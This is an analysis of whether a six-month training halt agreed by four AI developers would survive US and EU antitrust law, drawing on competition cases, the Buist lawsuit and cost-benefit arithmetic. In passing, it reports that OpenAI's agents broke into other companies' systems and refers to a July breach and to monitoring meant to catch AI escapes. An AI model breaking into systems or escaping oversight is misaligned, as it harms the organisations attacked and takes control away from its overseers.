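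An important difference from a halt is that the carmakers held back *cleaner* technology. More competition would have reduced pollution even for people who had never bought a diesel car, and the agreement took that benefit away. The developers would say that slowing competition between them makes outsiders safer. The 1969 smog case differs from a halt in the same way.

It is not clear how much this difference would help under Article 101(1). The Commission's theory concerned customers' choices, and Hornkohl and Jorna note that it did not decide whether the cars met emission standards. Under *BIDS*, a benefit to outsiders is considered mainly under the exemption. The developers may also have a weaker argument on customer harm than the carmakers had. Many drivers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust, because everyone shares the cleaner air, and the Commission had to show that customers cared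 about the tanks. It would not need internal documents to show that AI customers care about better models.

Hornkohl and Jorna conclude that competitors may cooperate but may not "limit the full potential of any type of technology". Their conclusion is broader than the decision. The competition department's letter also lists cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further, and explains why. The last column of the table suggests the nearest equivalent for AI developers.

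| What the carmakers did | The department's view | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated tank sizes and refill distances | Unlawful | A common ceiling on training runs |
| Developed software together for dosing the fluid | No further investigation, since each company fitted it to its own cars | Shared software for testing models |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | No further investigation, since each could demand more | Minimum safety tests that each developer may exceed |
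| Focused joint development on one type of system | No further investigation, since each could develop and sell others | Joint work on one safety method |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | No further investigation, if they did not use it to coordinate in the market | Joint lobbying for a legal limit on training |

Several of the reasons depend on whether each company stayed free to do more. The example halt removes that freedom because it sets a common maximum, whereas a common minimum would not. The developers could point out that they may still improve their models with smaller runs and better methods, much as the carmakers could develop other systems. But the carmakers had only chosen where to put their joint effort and had not promised to avoid the alternatives, whereas the halt forbids large runs altogether.

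The letter gives the department's views and does not bind the Commission, but it is a fairly practical guide. Four developers that wanted to cooperate on safety could do quite a lot without agreeing on a ceiling.

### Do the research laws cover an agreement not to do research?

The United States and the European Union have special rules for competitors who do research together, and at first these seem promising for a safety agreement. Congress passed the American law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, in 1984 to cover research and extended it to production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the parties notify the authorities in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, instead of three times as much.

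The Act covers ventures set up for purposes such as running experiments, testing, and collecting and exchanging research information. Four developers that built a joint laboratory to test models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify. An agreement not to start training runs is not a venture for any of those purposes.

The developers could try putting the halt inside a joint laboratory, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict a party's *other* research and development, unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of confidential information that a party has contributed. A developer might accept a narrow restriction of that kind on the engineers who see a rival's secrets, but a general stop on large training runs goes far beyond what the exception allows.

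Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that develop technical standards, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part in them. Developers that agreed on a halt in a standards committee therefore could not claim the organisation's protection.

In Europe, Regulation 2023/1066 exempts whole categories of research agreements without a case-by-case assessment. Felstead quotes its reasoning that consumers generally benefit from "the increased volume and effectiveness of research and development", whereas a halt reduces that volume.

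The regulation is more relaxed than the American Act in one respect. While a joint project lasts, the parties may agree not to do competing research in the same field. The agreement may not outlast the project or cover unrelated fields. So a pause that lasted as long as a real joint research project might fit the wording. But competitors qualify for the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the four developers have 90%.

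Falling outside these laws does not make the halt illegal. The developers simply lose a shortcut, and the ordinary rules apply.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

American judges may soon have to consider whether slower AI progress is a loss customers can sue over. On September 18, 2026, six days after the chief executives' exchange about pacing the frontier, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. No ruling had been reported by early December.

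The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company that slows down by itself, or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts that AI could kill everyone, but argues that this is more likely if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

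They say the companies coordinated largely on September 12, but that the coordination began to take shape with the employee statement in July. Both events are weak evidence of an agreement. The July statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and in September Amodei's rivals mostly just agreed with him. Companies can agree that there is a danger without promising to slow down by any particular amount, and none of them publicly named a date, a limit on computing or a model that it would delay.

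Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the case will end at its first stage unless the complaint contains facts that make an agreement plausible. The subscribers may have such facts. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents ChatGPT-5.6's analysis of the complaint, which deserves some caution because an AI model wrote it. According to the analysis, the subscribers also allege that a working group had existed since July. The analysis adds that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, described several weeks of safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that SpaceXAI seems less involved. Such talks might have concerned testing or security rather than speed. The messages and meeting notes would show which, but the subscribers can demand them only if the judge lets the case continue.

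In a suit over the example halt, which the developers have signed, the second part of the subscribers' case would matter more. The subscribers argue that consumers are worse off when the main rivals agree to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce". The ChatGPT-5.6 analysis calls this an output theory, in which the companies restrict how quickly their products improve instead of how many they make.

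The theory has a sound economic basis. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for a product that improves less than it otherwise would gets less for her money, just as she would if the price had gone up. But a fall in quality is not obviously a limit on output in the sense of *Board of Regents*. If the judge treats it only as lower quality, the subscribers may have to prove harm to competition under the rule of reason.

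Subscribers who sue also have to prove their own losses, because even under the per se rule a private plaintiff must show that the agreement injured her. Suppose a halt delays a better model's arrival on a $20 plan from April to October, and the better model is worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. Each loses $30. For ten million subscribers the loss is $300 million, and triple damages would be $900 million. But a subscriber would have to show that the developer would have finished the model by April and included it in her plan rather than a more expensive one, and then put a value on a model that did not exist. The *Buist* subscribers sued within a week of the alleged agreement, which had hardly had time to delay anything.

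In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT users challenged Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI over an input. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, they complained that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A federal judge in California has dismissed the antitrust claim, but that deal was between a supplier and its customer, so the dismissal is a poor guide to how a court would treat an agreement among rivals.

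A plaintiff can win an injunction against an agreement more easily than damages, because a threatened loss can be enough for an injunction. In a case about the example halt, the best evidence of a threatened loss would be the developers' own plans for the training runs they had agreed not to start.

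## Does it matter that a halt is temporary?

Plants closed under the Irish beef plan would probably never have reopened, but the four AI developers could all start large training runs again after six months. Some of the Irish restrictions were also temporary. In paragraph 39 of *BIDS*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these time limits did not affect the finding that the agreement had an anticompetitive object. At most, they might help the agreement qualify for an exemption.

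Advocate General Trstenjak had already rejected two similar arguments in her 2008 *Opinion*. The processors described their cut in capacity as a one-off, but she replied that this did not rule out a restriction of competition (point 76). The effects would last in any case, since some restrictions on the departing companies ran for years. The levies were to last only one year, but she wrote that this could not generally rule out a restriction either (point 86).

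Paragraph 39 is an imperfect precedent for a halt. The Irish time limits applied to supporting clauses, while the main aim, an industry with fewer companies and less capacity, had no end date. The Court did not have to consider an agreement that would expire completely and leave every competitor in place. The developers would still struggle to explain why its reasoning should not apply to them. A short agreement to stop competing is still an agreement to stop competing. And if short agreements escaped the by-object category, competitors could sign a new one every six months.

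### Short restraints in American law

In the United States, a short restraint can still be illegal per se. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule to the Washington lawyers' boycott, although the city gave in after about two weeks. Under *Socony*, the offence is the agreement itself, so companies break the law as soon as they agree to fix prices.

The Chicago grain exchange's rule applied for just part of each day, which helped the exchange only when the Court examined the rule's effects. A developer making the same argument would first have to persuade the judge to apply the rule of reason.

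At characterization, the developers might argue that they have postponed training rather than reduced it. A run that starts in July instead of January still takes place, and the resulting model may even be better, because chips and methods will have improved. By contrast, if the owners of the ten plants shut them all for six months, their customers would never get the missing tonnes. The argument might make a judge hesitate to call the halt a plain limit on output, but the halt would still harm AI customers, who would permanently lose six months' use of a better model.

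### Seven weeks in Portuguese football

*CD Tondela*, the case about Portuguese football clubs during the pandemic, has more in common with a halt than the Irish case does. The clubs' agreement was a temporary response to a crisis, and it restricted an input, since clubs need players to put on matches. The top division's clubs made the agreement on April 7, 2020, and seven weeks later the Portuguese competition authority ordered them to suspend it. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2025) records that the authority still imposed fines in 2022. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

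Emiliou's advice was fairly favourable to the clubs. According to Wolters Kluwer's *No-Poach Agreements and the "by object" v "by effect" Clásico*, he thought that agreements not to hire rivals' workers normally restrict competition by object, but that this one might do so only by effect. Hausfeld's *Straying Offside?* attributes the exception to an unusual combination of facts, including the agreement's narrow scope and limited duration. The law firm White & Case adds that players could still move to and from foreign clubs, that they would earn more from their own clubs than from the state's temporary employment scheme, and that European competition authorities had acknowledged a few weeks earlier that businesses might need to cooperate. The agreement's limited duration therefore helped the clubs with Emiliou, but only in combination with these other facts.

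In its 2026 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the disruption of the season and the clubs' argument about fair matches. It did not treat the agreement's short duration as a reason in itself to spare the clubs. It also held that a court must classify such an agreement as restrictive by object unless it can give specific reasons, based on the agreement's content, aims and context, for not doing so.

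*Tondela Ruling* (2026), a commentary on a Spanish commercial law blog, has a sardonic heading saying that cartels are prohibited "except if they are benign cartels". The Court's exception is narrower than that, and less useful to the developers, because it requires an aim that promotes competition.

Much of the judgment applies outside sport, including the point that a crisis does not by itself justify an exception. The Court also said that sport has no general exemption from competition law, and that the prohibition covers agreements about "resources of any kind" that companies need for production. These points mostly count against a halt. The reasoning that helped the clubs is harder to apply to a halt, because it depends on how a sports league works.

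The closest competition argument for an AI halt is that one developer might otherwise use its models to build better ones so quickly that nobody could catch up. But companies in an ordinary market are supposed to try to get ahead, and a halt would preserve the leader's position. The football clubs also made their agreement after the pandemic had already stopped play, whereas an AI agreement would itself stop the competition.

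### How long is six months in AI?

Six months is a small part of a meat plant's working life, but a frontier model may be out of date within that time. European courts have to consider how a market really works, so an authority could argue that six months is a long time in the market for frontier AI.

One way to measure the loss is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In June, Felstead gave the doubling time for this horizon as roughly four months. At that rate, a six-month halt that stopped all progress would forgo 1.5 doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. A time horizon of four hours would stay at four hours when it could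 have reached about 11.

The result depends heavily on the rate. In six months, the time horizon would grow fourfold if it doubled every three months, and twofold if it doubled every six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is within 10% of four months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.2 in six months. The horizons are less certain than the doubling time, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is getting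 even harder.

A plaintiff would probably quote the factor of 2.8, but it overstates what customers would lose from the example halt, because the halt would not stop all progress. A model that can do tasks 2.8 times as long is also not worth 2.8 times as much to somebody who mostly wants help with email.

### A six-week delay worth two or three days

A halt on only one kind of AI work might achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week pretraining delay like Anthropic's, with other research continuing, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was a slight underestimate.

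That is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. The same share of six months would be 9 to 13 days, but there is no good reason to expect the share to hold. A six-month halt would affect more planned runs, and in the example, three rivals would also stop. The estimate does show that a halt's length can be a poor guide to how much delay it causes.

A shorter restriction can even cause a longer delay. Amodei also wants companies to wait before they use a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The wait applies to each new model, whereas a pretraining delay happens once. All these figures are rough, because they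 come from a model of events that have not happened. But they suggest that a court should pay at least as much attention to what the developers stop doing as to how long they stop.

The estimates create a difficulty for the developers, who would like to argue that a halt delays products very little and dangerous capabilities a great deal. The reverse could be true. Subscribers might wait six months, from April to October, for a new model, while other research continued and dangerous capabilities arrived only a few days later than they would have without the halt. The developers could reply that they wanted time for safety work, which can be valuable even if capabilities arrive on schedule. That would be a good answer if the halt required any safety work, but the example halt does not.

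### A fixed date or a safety test

The example halt ends after six months whether or not anything has become safer. The alternative is to stop until the developer passes a safety test, as in the 2023 coordinated pausing scheme. The test could cover existing models and the developer's safeguards, because the next model would not exist yet.

Suppose the four developers would be ready to pass such a test after 2, 3, 5 and 11 months. The table shows when each could resume large training runs under three rules.

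| Developer | Ready to pass | Fixed six months | When it passes its own test | When all four have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 2 | Month 11 |
| B | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 3 | Month 11 |
| C | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 5 | Month 11 |
| D | Month 11 | Month 6 | Month 11 | Month 11 |

The fixed date makes A wait four months after it is ready and lets D resume five months before it is ready. The developers would struggle to defend either result on safety grounds.

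If each developer resumes training when it passes its own test, no developer waits without a safety reason, and developers can compete to be ready first. This arrangement is closer to a minimum safety standard than to a common ceiling on training, and the carmakers' case suggests that European officials are more lenient toward common minimums than common ceilings. It is probably the easiest kind of halt to defend, though a plaintiff could still object that rivals had agreed on when each may develop a product.

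The last rule is much worse for competition. D's failure keeps A out for nine extra months, so a developer that has fallen behind could protect itself by putting off the work needed to pass.

Unlike a fixed date, a test also creates the risk that the halt never ends because nobody passes. If the developers write and mark the test themselves, they control how long the halt lasts. They could agree to resume after passing the test or after six months, whichever came first. This would limit the harm to customers, but D would again resume before it was ready. Amodei's waiting period would instead start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency, not the companies, could extend it.

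### Where the length of a halt does count

The length of a halt matters most once a court looks at its effects. A shorter halt usually causes less harm for an authority or plaintiff to prove. But the harm can continue after the halt ends. If the developers never make up the lost time, every later model will also arrive late, and customers could stay up to six months behind for years.

Length also matters when the developers have to show that the halt was necessary. In *CD Tondela*, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that some agreements with a legitimate public-interest objective can fall outside Article 101(1). This does not apply to restrictions by object, and the Court described it as covering coordination between an association and its member companies, so four developers acting on their own might not qualify. If they did, they would have to prove that no less restrictive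 measure would work equally well. They would face a similar question under the exemption. In either case, they would need evidence that the safety work takes six months and could not be done in four, and a round number for the halt's length would look suspicious.

Damages depend on how late the better model arrives, which may differ from the length of the halt. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost each subscriber $30, or $300 million across ten million subscribers. If the developers caught up quickly and the model arrived only one month late, the loss would be $5 each, or $50 million, before tripling.

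A short halt could also be over before anyone obtained an order to stop it. The Portuguese authority imposed an interim measure quickly but took two years to reach its final decision. If the developers had already resumed training, an injunction against the halt would achieve little, though they could still face fines and claims for damages.

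## Can safety benefits justify a halt under European law?

An American judge would probably refuse to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against a loss of competition, but a European court could. The developers could argue that the halt falls outside Article 101(1) because it serves a legitimate public aim, or they could accept that it restricts competition and claim the Article 101(3) exemption. The public-aim argument is easier to prove, but a court probably wouldn't allow it for the example halt. The exemption is open to any agreement, but the developers would have to prove that the halt makes their own customers safer, and roughly by how much.

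### Lawyers, accountants and swimmers

The public-aim argument began with a 1993 Dutch Bar regulation that stopped lawyers from going into partnership with accountants, though they could do so with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents. Two lawyers and a Price Waterhouse tax firm challenged the ban, and a Dutch court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it was lawful. The CJEU answered in *Wouters v Algemene Raad van de Nederlandse Orde van Advocaten* (2002).

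The judges accepted that the ban restricted competition. Business clients often need both legal and accounting advice, which a combined firm could offer in one place, perhaps more cheaply. The ban was therefore liable to "limit production and technical development", the same treaty wording that fits a halt on training. But the judges held that it did not infringe the prohibition. Dutch lawyers must serve only their client and keep the client's secrets, whereas accountants who certify a company's accounts give outsiders an opinion on them. The Bar could reasonably have concluded that a lawyer in a combined firm would find it hard to stay independent and discreet.

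That test was generous. The judges asked only what the Bar "could reasonably have considered" necessary, which left it some room for judgment. They didn't ask whether clients gained more from independent lawyers than they lost in convenience, or quantify either. Developers who faced the same test would not have to quantify the harm from a catastrophe.

In *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the CJEU applied the test to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules and added that a restriction must be proportionate to its aim. Two long-distance swimmers had failed tests for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. They argued that the limit of 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine was too low, because the body makes a little nandrolone naturally and eating boar meat can raise the level. The judges replied that in the studies published at the time, the average natural level was 20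 times lower than the limit, and the highest was nearly a third below it. They refused to consider later research. On that reasoning, a court should judge a halt by what scientists knew when the developers signed it, which matters because the evidence about AI changes every few months.

### Why a halt probably cannot use this argument

The argument applies much less widely since the CJEU's *European Superleague Company* (2023). FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required clubs to get their approval for any new competition, but had no transparent, objective criteria for granting it. They also threatened to punish clubs and players who joined an unapproved one. The Court found a restriction by object and held that such conduct cannot benefit from *Wouters*, whatever its aim. In *CD Tondela*, it explained that such conduct harms users and consumers too much to be justified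 and proportionate. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains that a court may therefore consider the public aim only after ruling out a restriction by object.

So in Europe, too, the outcome depends on how a court characterizes the halt. A court might well find that a common ceiling on training restricts competition by object, especially after the case about the carmakers' small tanks. The developers could not then rely on *Wouters*, even if the danger were grave and their evidence excellent. They could try to rely on it if the court found only restrictive effects.

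The CJEU most recently set out what they would have to show in *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (July 2026). The German football federation regulates how clubs and players may use agents. For example, it bans commissions on the transfer of minors and makes agents register. The agents do not belong to the federation, and some argued that it had no right to regulate them. The judges held that the federation could still rely on *Wouters* if its rules did not restrict competition by object and served a legitimate public aim. The rules must also be suited to that aim, go no further than necessary, and not harm competition out of proportion to the public interest in achieving it.

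Reducing the risk of catastrophe is a legitimate and important public aim, so the developers might pass the last of those tests. They would find it harder to show necessity, for reasons that also arise under the exemption.

### Would the argument have worked before 2023?

The basic formula does not confine *Wouters* to professional or sporting bodies. The CJEU has always referred to *agreements between undertakings* as well as decisions of associations, and before *Superleague* a lawyer for four AI developers could have built a case on that wording. In *Superleague*, the court wrote only that the case law applies "in particular" to rules of professional and sporting associations.

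It would have been a weak case. The German court that referred *ROGON* observed that the exception had so far covered only rules made by professional bodies with regulatory powers conferred by law and by sports bodies organising their own competitions. The Dutch parliament had made the Bar responsible for the proper practice of law, and the government could annul rules contrary to the public interest. Nobody has given four AI companies a comparable responsibility for deciding how much risk the public should run.

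The Irish beef case supports the same conclusion. Six years after *Wouters*, the CJEU still held that the processors' reasons could be considered only under the exemption, even though the processors had official backing and had formed a company to run the plan. Merely creating a joint body therefore does not allow such reasons to be considered outside the exemption.

The Portuguese football clubs in *CD Tondela* have come closer than any other group of competitors to qualifying for this justification. They made their agreement themselves, but the national league took part and apparently endorsed it. The judges rejected the Commission's argument that only an association's formal rules could qualify. The coordination must still involve an association, however, and one that four companies created to sign a halt would hardly resemble a bar association or a football league.

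The judges also required whoever relies on the exception to prove every condition with "convincing arguments and evidence". That sounds stricter than asking what the Dutch Bar could reasonably have considered. Even so, if a court found that the halt restricted competition only by effect, the developers should probably try this argument before the exemption, because they would not have to show that their customers were better off overall.

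### The washing machines that passed

Unlike *Wouters*, the exemption does not depend on who the parties are. The best precedent for a safety halt is the European Commission's decision of January 24, 1999 on CECED, an association of European makers of household appliances.

European energy labels graded washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. Manufacturers with about 90% of the market, and later 95%, agreed to stop making and importing machines graded E, F or G after 1997, and most of those graded D after 1999. An independent consultant collected each company's figures and reported only the totals. The industry had some of the usual signs of trouble: most households already owned a washing machine, the value of sales was falling, and factories were running at no more than about 75% of capacity.

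The Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition. The agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, although the affected grades accounted for only 10–11% of machines sold. Upgrading a machine to grade C would cost roughly €6 to €60. The agreement also assured companies that had specialised in efficient machines that their rivals would no longer undercut them with cheap, inefficient ones.

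The Commission exempted the agreement anyway, because it expected buyers to save money. Once efficient machines had replaced all the old ones, European households would use 7.5 terawatt-hours less electricity a year, out of 38. Buyers would recover the higher price in 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they washed and what they paid for electricity. An average machine lasted 12 years, so even buyers who took 40 months would have more than eight years of savings left.

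The Commission then valued the pollution that power stations would no longer produce, pricing the damage from carbon dioxide at €41 to €61 a tonne and adding figures for other pollutants. The benefits to society came to more than seven times the extra amount buyers would pay. The Commission wrote that this would give consumers a fair share of the benefits even if individual buyers gained nothing.

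That remark is among the most helpful to AI developers in European competition law. It means that customers can receive their fair share of the benefits as members of the public, by being spared a harm. But the Commission did not have to rely on it, because buyers also gained individually. The saving was also easy to establish by running a grade C machine and a grade F machine and comparing the meter readings.

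### The coal plants that failed

In September 2013 the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), did a similar calculation and came to the opposite conclusion. As part of a national energy agreement, electricity producers planned to close five coal-fired power stations built in the 1980s, which had about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The plan closely resembled a crisis cartel in form, since competitors would have jointly removed capacity from the market, but its purpose was to protect the environment.

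ACM estimated that electricity prices would rise by a little under 1%, costing users about €75 million a year. It valued the reduction in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot at about €30 million a year. Because this benefit was smaller than the cost to users, ACM advised that the plan was unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

ACM valued the reduction in the plants' carbon dioxide emissions at zero. European power stations need a permit for every tonne they emit, and the law caps the total number of permits. If the five plants closed, other companies could use their permits and emit the same amount. ACM did not doubt that climate change was dangerous, but it counted only the benefits that closing these plants would produce. The plants closed a few years later anyway, after the government set efficiency standards that they couldn't meet.

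The developers would face the same question. The example halt leaves outsiders free to train whatever they want, and they might find it easier to buy chips or hire engineers while the four leaders are not starting large runs. The comparison isn't exact, because no fixed amount of dangerous training is bound to happen, and a weaker developer may be unable to do what a leader has postponed. But showing that advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough, and the developers would have to estimate how much of the risk had moved elsewhere.

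### When do benefits to outsiders count?

Most of the people a catastrophe would harm do not pay for a frontier model. The Commission explained how it treats such people in the sustainability agreements chapter of its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, usually called the Horizontal Guidelines. It defines sustainability agreements broadly enough to cover pollution, human rights and animal welfare, but does not mention AI. Its approach to fair shares should still carry over, because it was interpreting Article 101(3).

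The Commission recognises that customers can benefit from an agreement in several ways. They may get a product that works better or costs less to run. They may value knowing that the product does less harm to others, and be willing to pay more for it. They may also share in benefits to the wider public, which the Commission calls collective benefits. Collective benefits count only if the customers belong to the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it, and only the part that reaches the customers can be set against their losses.

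Motorists who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. But Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton probably don't live near the fields that need less water and fertiliser, so the local environmental benefit goes to other people.

The guidelines are narrower than the Commission's approach to the washing machines, where it compared buyers' costs with the benefits to society as a whole. To justify a halt under the guidelines, developers would have to start with the benefits to their own customers, rather than counting the lives of everyone in the world.

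This hardly matters for the very worst catastrophes. If everyone on Earth would die, subscribers have as much to gain from prevention as anyone else. It matters much more for smaller disasters. An attack that shut down hospitals in a country with few subscribers would raise the same problem as the cotton fields, because most of the people harmed would not be subscribers. So the developers' strongest case under the guidelines concerns the most extreme danger, which is also the hardest to prove.

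The guidelines bind the Commission but not the CJEU. In *Superleague*, the court required a favourable effect on *all* categories of users in the markets concerned. For a halt, these users would include households, businesses that build products on frontier models, and those businesses' customers.

### How the halt measures up against the four conditions

**The benefit must be proven.** It has to be an objective advantage in the markets concerned, so relief for the parties does not count. In *Superleague*, the judges also required "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that make up for the loss of competition. A lower risk of catastrophe may not count as an efficiency gain. The washing machine decision suggests that avoided harm can qualify, but those manufacturers had to build better machines to avoid it, and a halt alone would not produce anything. The developers could argue that technical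 progress with fewer disasters is better progress, but they would be more convincing if the example halt required any safety research.

Crisis cartels typically fail the condition that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The consultants who recommended the Irish plan expected it to save the processing industry 18 million Irish pounds, and expected related efficiency measures to save another 14 million. But the plan weakened the competition that might have forced the processors to share those savings with consumers, and the High Court found that the processors had not met this condition.

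The Commission has exempted some crisis cartels, though. It allowed capacity cuts by makers of synthetic fibres in 1984 and by Dutch brickmakers in 1994, reasoning that customers would eventually benefit from a healthier industry that still competed. In those cases too, the companies had to benefit before anyone else could.

A halt would not fail for this reason. If a catastrophe becomes less likely, each subscriber is safer immediately, whether or not the developers face competition. The developers cannot keep the benefit for themselves or charge extra for it. The aim of protecting outsiders therefore helps them here, although it does very little for them under Article 101(1). The benefit must still be large enough to make up for what the subscribers lose.

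**No unnecessary restriction.** The developers can explain well why they need an agreement at all, since a company that stops alone may achieve very little. The Commission accepts in the guidelines that competitors may need to act together when the first company to do the right thing would be at a disadvantage.

It is harder for the developers to explain why they need this particular agreement. A court would ask whether a realistic, less restrictive alternative would bring the same benefit. The obvious candidates are shared safety tests, minimum security standards, and a pause that applies only to a developer that fails a test. The washing machine makers gave up the wasteful grades and kept competing on the rest. The example halt stops every new large training run, however carefully the developer plans to conduct it, as if the manufacturers had agreed to stop introducing new washing machines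 altogether.

The Irish plan had a similar weakness. Trstenjak pointed out that a processor had to either leave the industry or keep all its plants, so it could not close an inefficient plant and keep running its better ones. The plan therefore did not reliably remove the plants that competition would have removed.

The developers might answer that nobody can yet tell a safe run from a dangerous one. If that is true, a blanket halt is easier to defend, because the narrower alternatives depend on tests that don't work. But the developers would then find it harder to show that stopping large runs for six months reduces the risk. They would also have to explain why the danger begins at the amount of computing they chose.

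**The agreement must not eliminate competition.** The four developers would not necessarily fail this condition because they have 90% of the revenue. The judges in *Superleague* said that a large market share can indicate that an agreement eliminates competition, but that a court may also consider whether other forms of competition continue. The washing machine makers had 95% of the market and still passed, since they went on competing on price and other features. Under the guidelines, it can be enough that the parties still compete vigorously on one important aspect, such as price. A brief loss of competition is also acceptable if it doesn't affect competition afterwards.

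The halt would probably pass on that basis, because the developers would still compete on price and everything else except large new training runs. An authority could object that customers choose a frontier model mainly for what it can do, so price competition is a poor substitute for competition on capability. It might also argue that six months without large runs would have a lasting effect on the market. Both objections are reasonable, but they seem less serious than the difficulty of proving the safety benefit.

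### How small a reduction in risk would be enough?

Suppose that 100 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a halt deprives them of 5% of that value for six months. Each loses $6, and together they lose $600 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all of them, and that a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use to judge safety rules. The catastrophe would cost the subscribers $1,000 trillion. The halt breaks even if it reduces the probability of that loss by 6 in 10 million.

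If the probability of catastrophe were 1%, the halt would only have to lower it to 0.99994%. It would have to save 60 subscribers' lives on average. It would also save about 4,700 other people worldwide, but they would not count under the Horizontal Guidelines.

The cost to subscribers makes little difference to the conclusion, and the kind of disaster matters far more. If each subscriber lost $5 a month, as in the earlier example of a delayed model, the total would be $3 billion and the halt would break even at 3 in a million.

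| What the halt might prevent | Loss to the subscribers | Reduction in probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The death of all 100 million subscribers | $1,000 trillion | 6 in 10 million |
| The death of 10 million people, spread evenly over a world population of 8 billion | $1.25 trillion | About 1 in 2,000 |
| A cyberattack that costs subscribers $30 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 50 |

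Developers would therefore face an awkward choice between relying on the risk of cyberattacks and relying on the risk of extinction. Their evidence would probably be strongest for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into other companies' systems. But the halt would have to make such an attack much less likely before the benefit outweighed the harm to subscribers. Almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough, but there are no past cases from which to estimate that reduction.

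### Why the arithmetic does not settle the matter

The same calculation could equally justify agreements that nobody would want to permit. Suppose AI chip makers fixed their prices and cost their customers $600 million. They could argue that higher chip prices slow AI development and so reduce the risk of extinction by 6 in 10 million, and nobody could prove them wrong. If a court accepted this argument from AI developers without requiring anything more, it would have trouble rejecting it from chip makers.

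The parties must show with "a sufficient degree of probability" that the agreement produces the benefit they claim. The catastrophe itself doesn't have to be likely. The benefit of a sprinkler system can be proved even if the building will probably never catch fire, because engineers can test sprinklers and insurers have records of thousands of fires. The developers would need comparable grounds for saying that six months without large training runs lowers the risk, even if they could give only a rough figure. Public authorities in the EU may sometimes act as a precaution before a danger is proved, but companies that want an exemption must prove that they qualify for it.

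The developers would have some evidence from the July breach, and their own tests may reveal worse. If the authority had to answer that evidence and could not, a court could treat the burden of proof as met. But the evidence mostly shows that AI is dangerous, and the developers would also need evidence of what the halt changes. For instance, they might show that a monitoring system will be ready in five months, that it would catch most escapes, and that without a halt they would have started the next large run before then. An authority's experts could at least examine a claim that specific.

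The developers would also have to show that the halt does not make matters worse by helping less careful rivals catch up. Suppose the halt has an 80% chance of reducing the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and a 20% chance of raising it by 5 in 100,000. The halt would probably help, but on average it would raise the probability by 2 in a million. With $1,000 trillion at stake, subscribers would face an expected loss of $2 billion, more than three times what they lose from using older models.

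These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. When the break-even point is 6 in 10 million, even a slight chance that the halt makes things worse can reverse the result, and any estimate of catastrophic risk is uncertain by thousands of times that amount. The developers could reduce the problem by bringing more companies into the halt, but a wider agreement would also remove more competition.

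The $600 million also leaves out most of the benefits a better model might have brought. It values the lost improvement at 5% of a subscription, but a better model might also help a hospital diagnose patients or a laboratory find a drug sooner. If six months' use of it would have prevented one death for every million subscribers, that would be 100 deaths, worth $1 billion on the same assumptions, and the break-even point would rise from 6 to 16 in 10 million. An authority could easily find support for such a figure, because AI developers regularly tell customers and investors how much good their next models will do.

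## Would government approval or an outside auditor change the answer?

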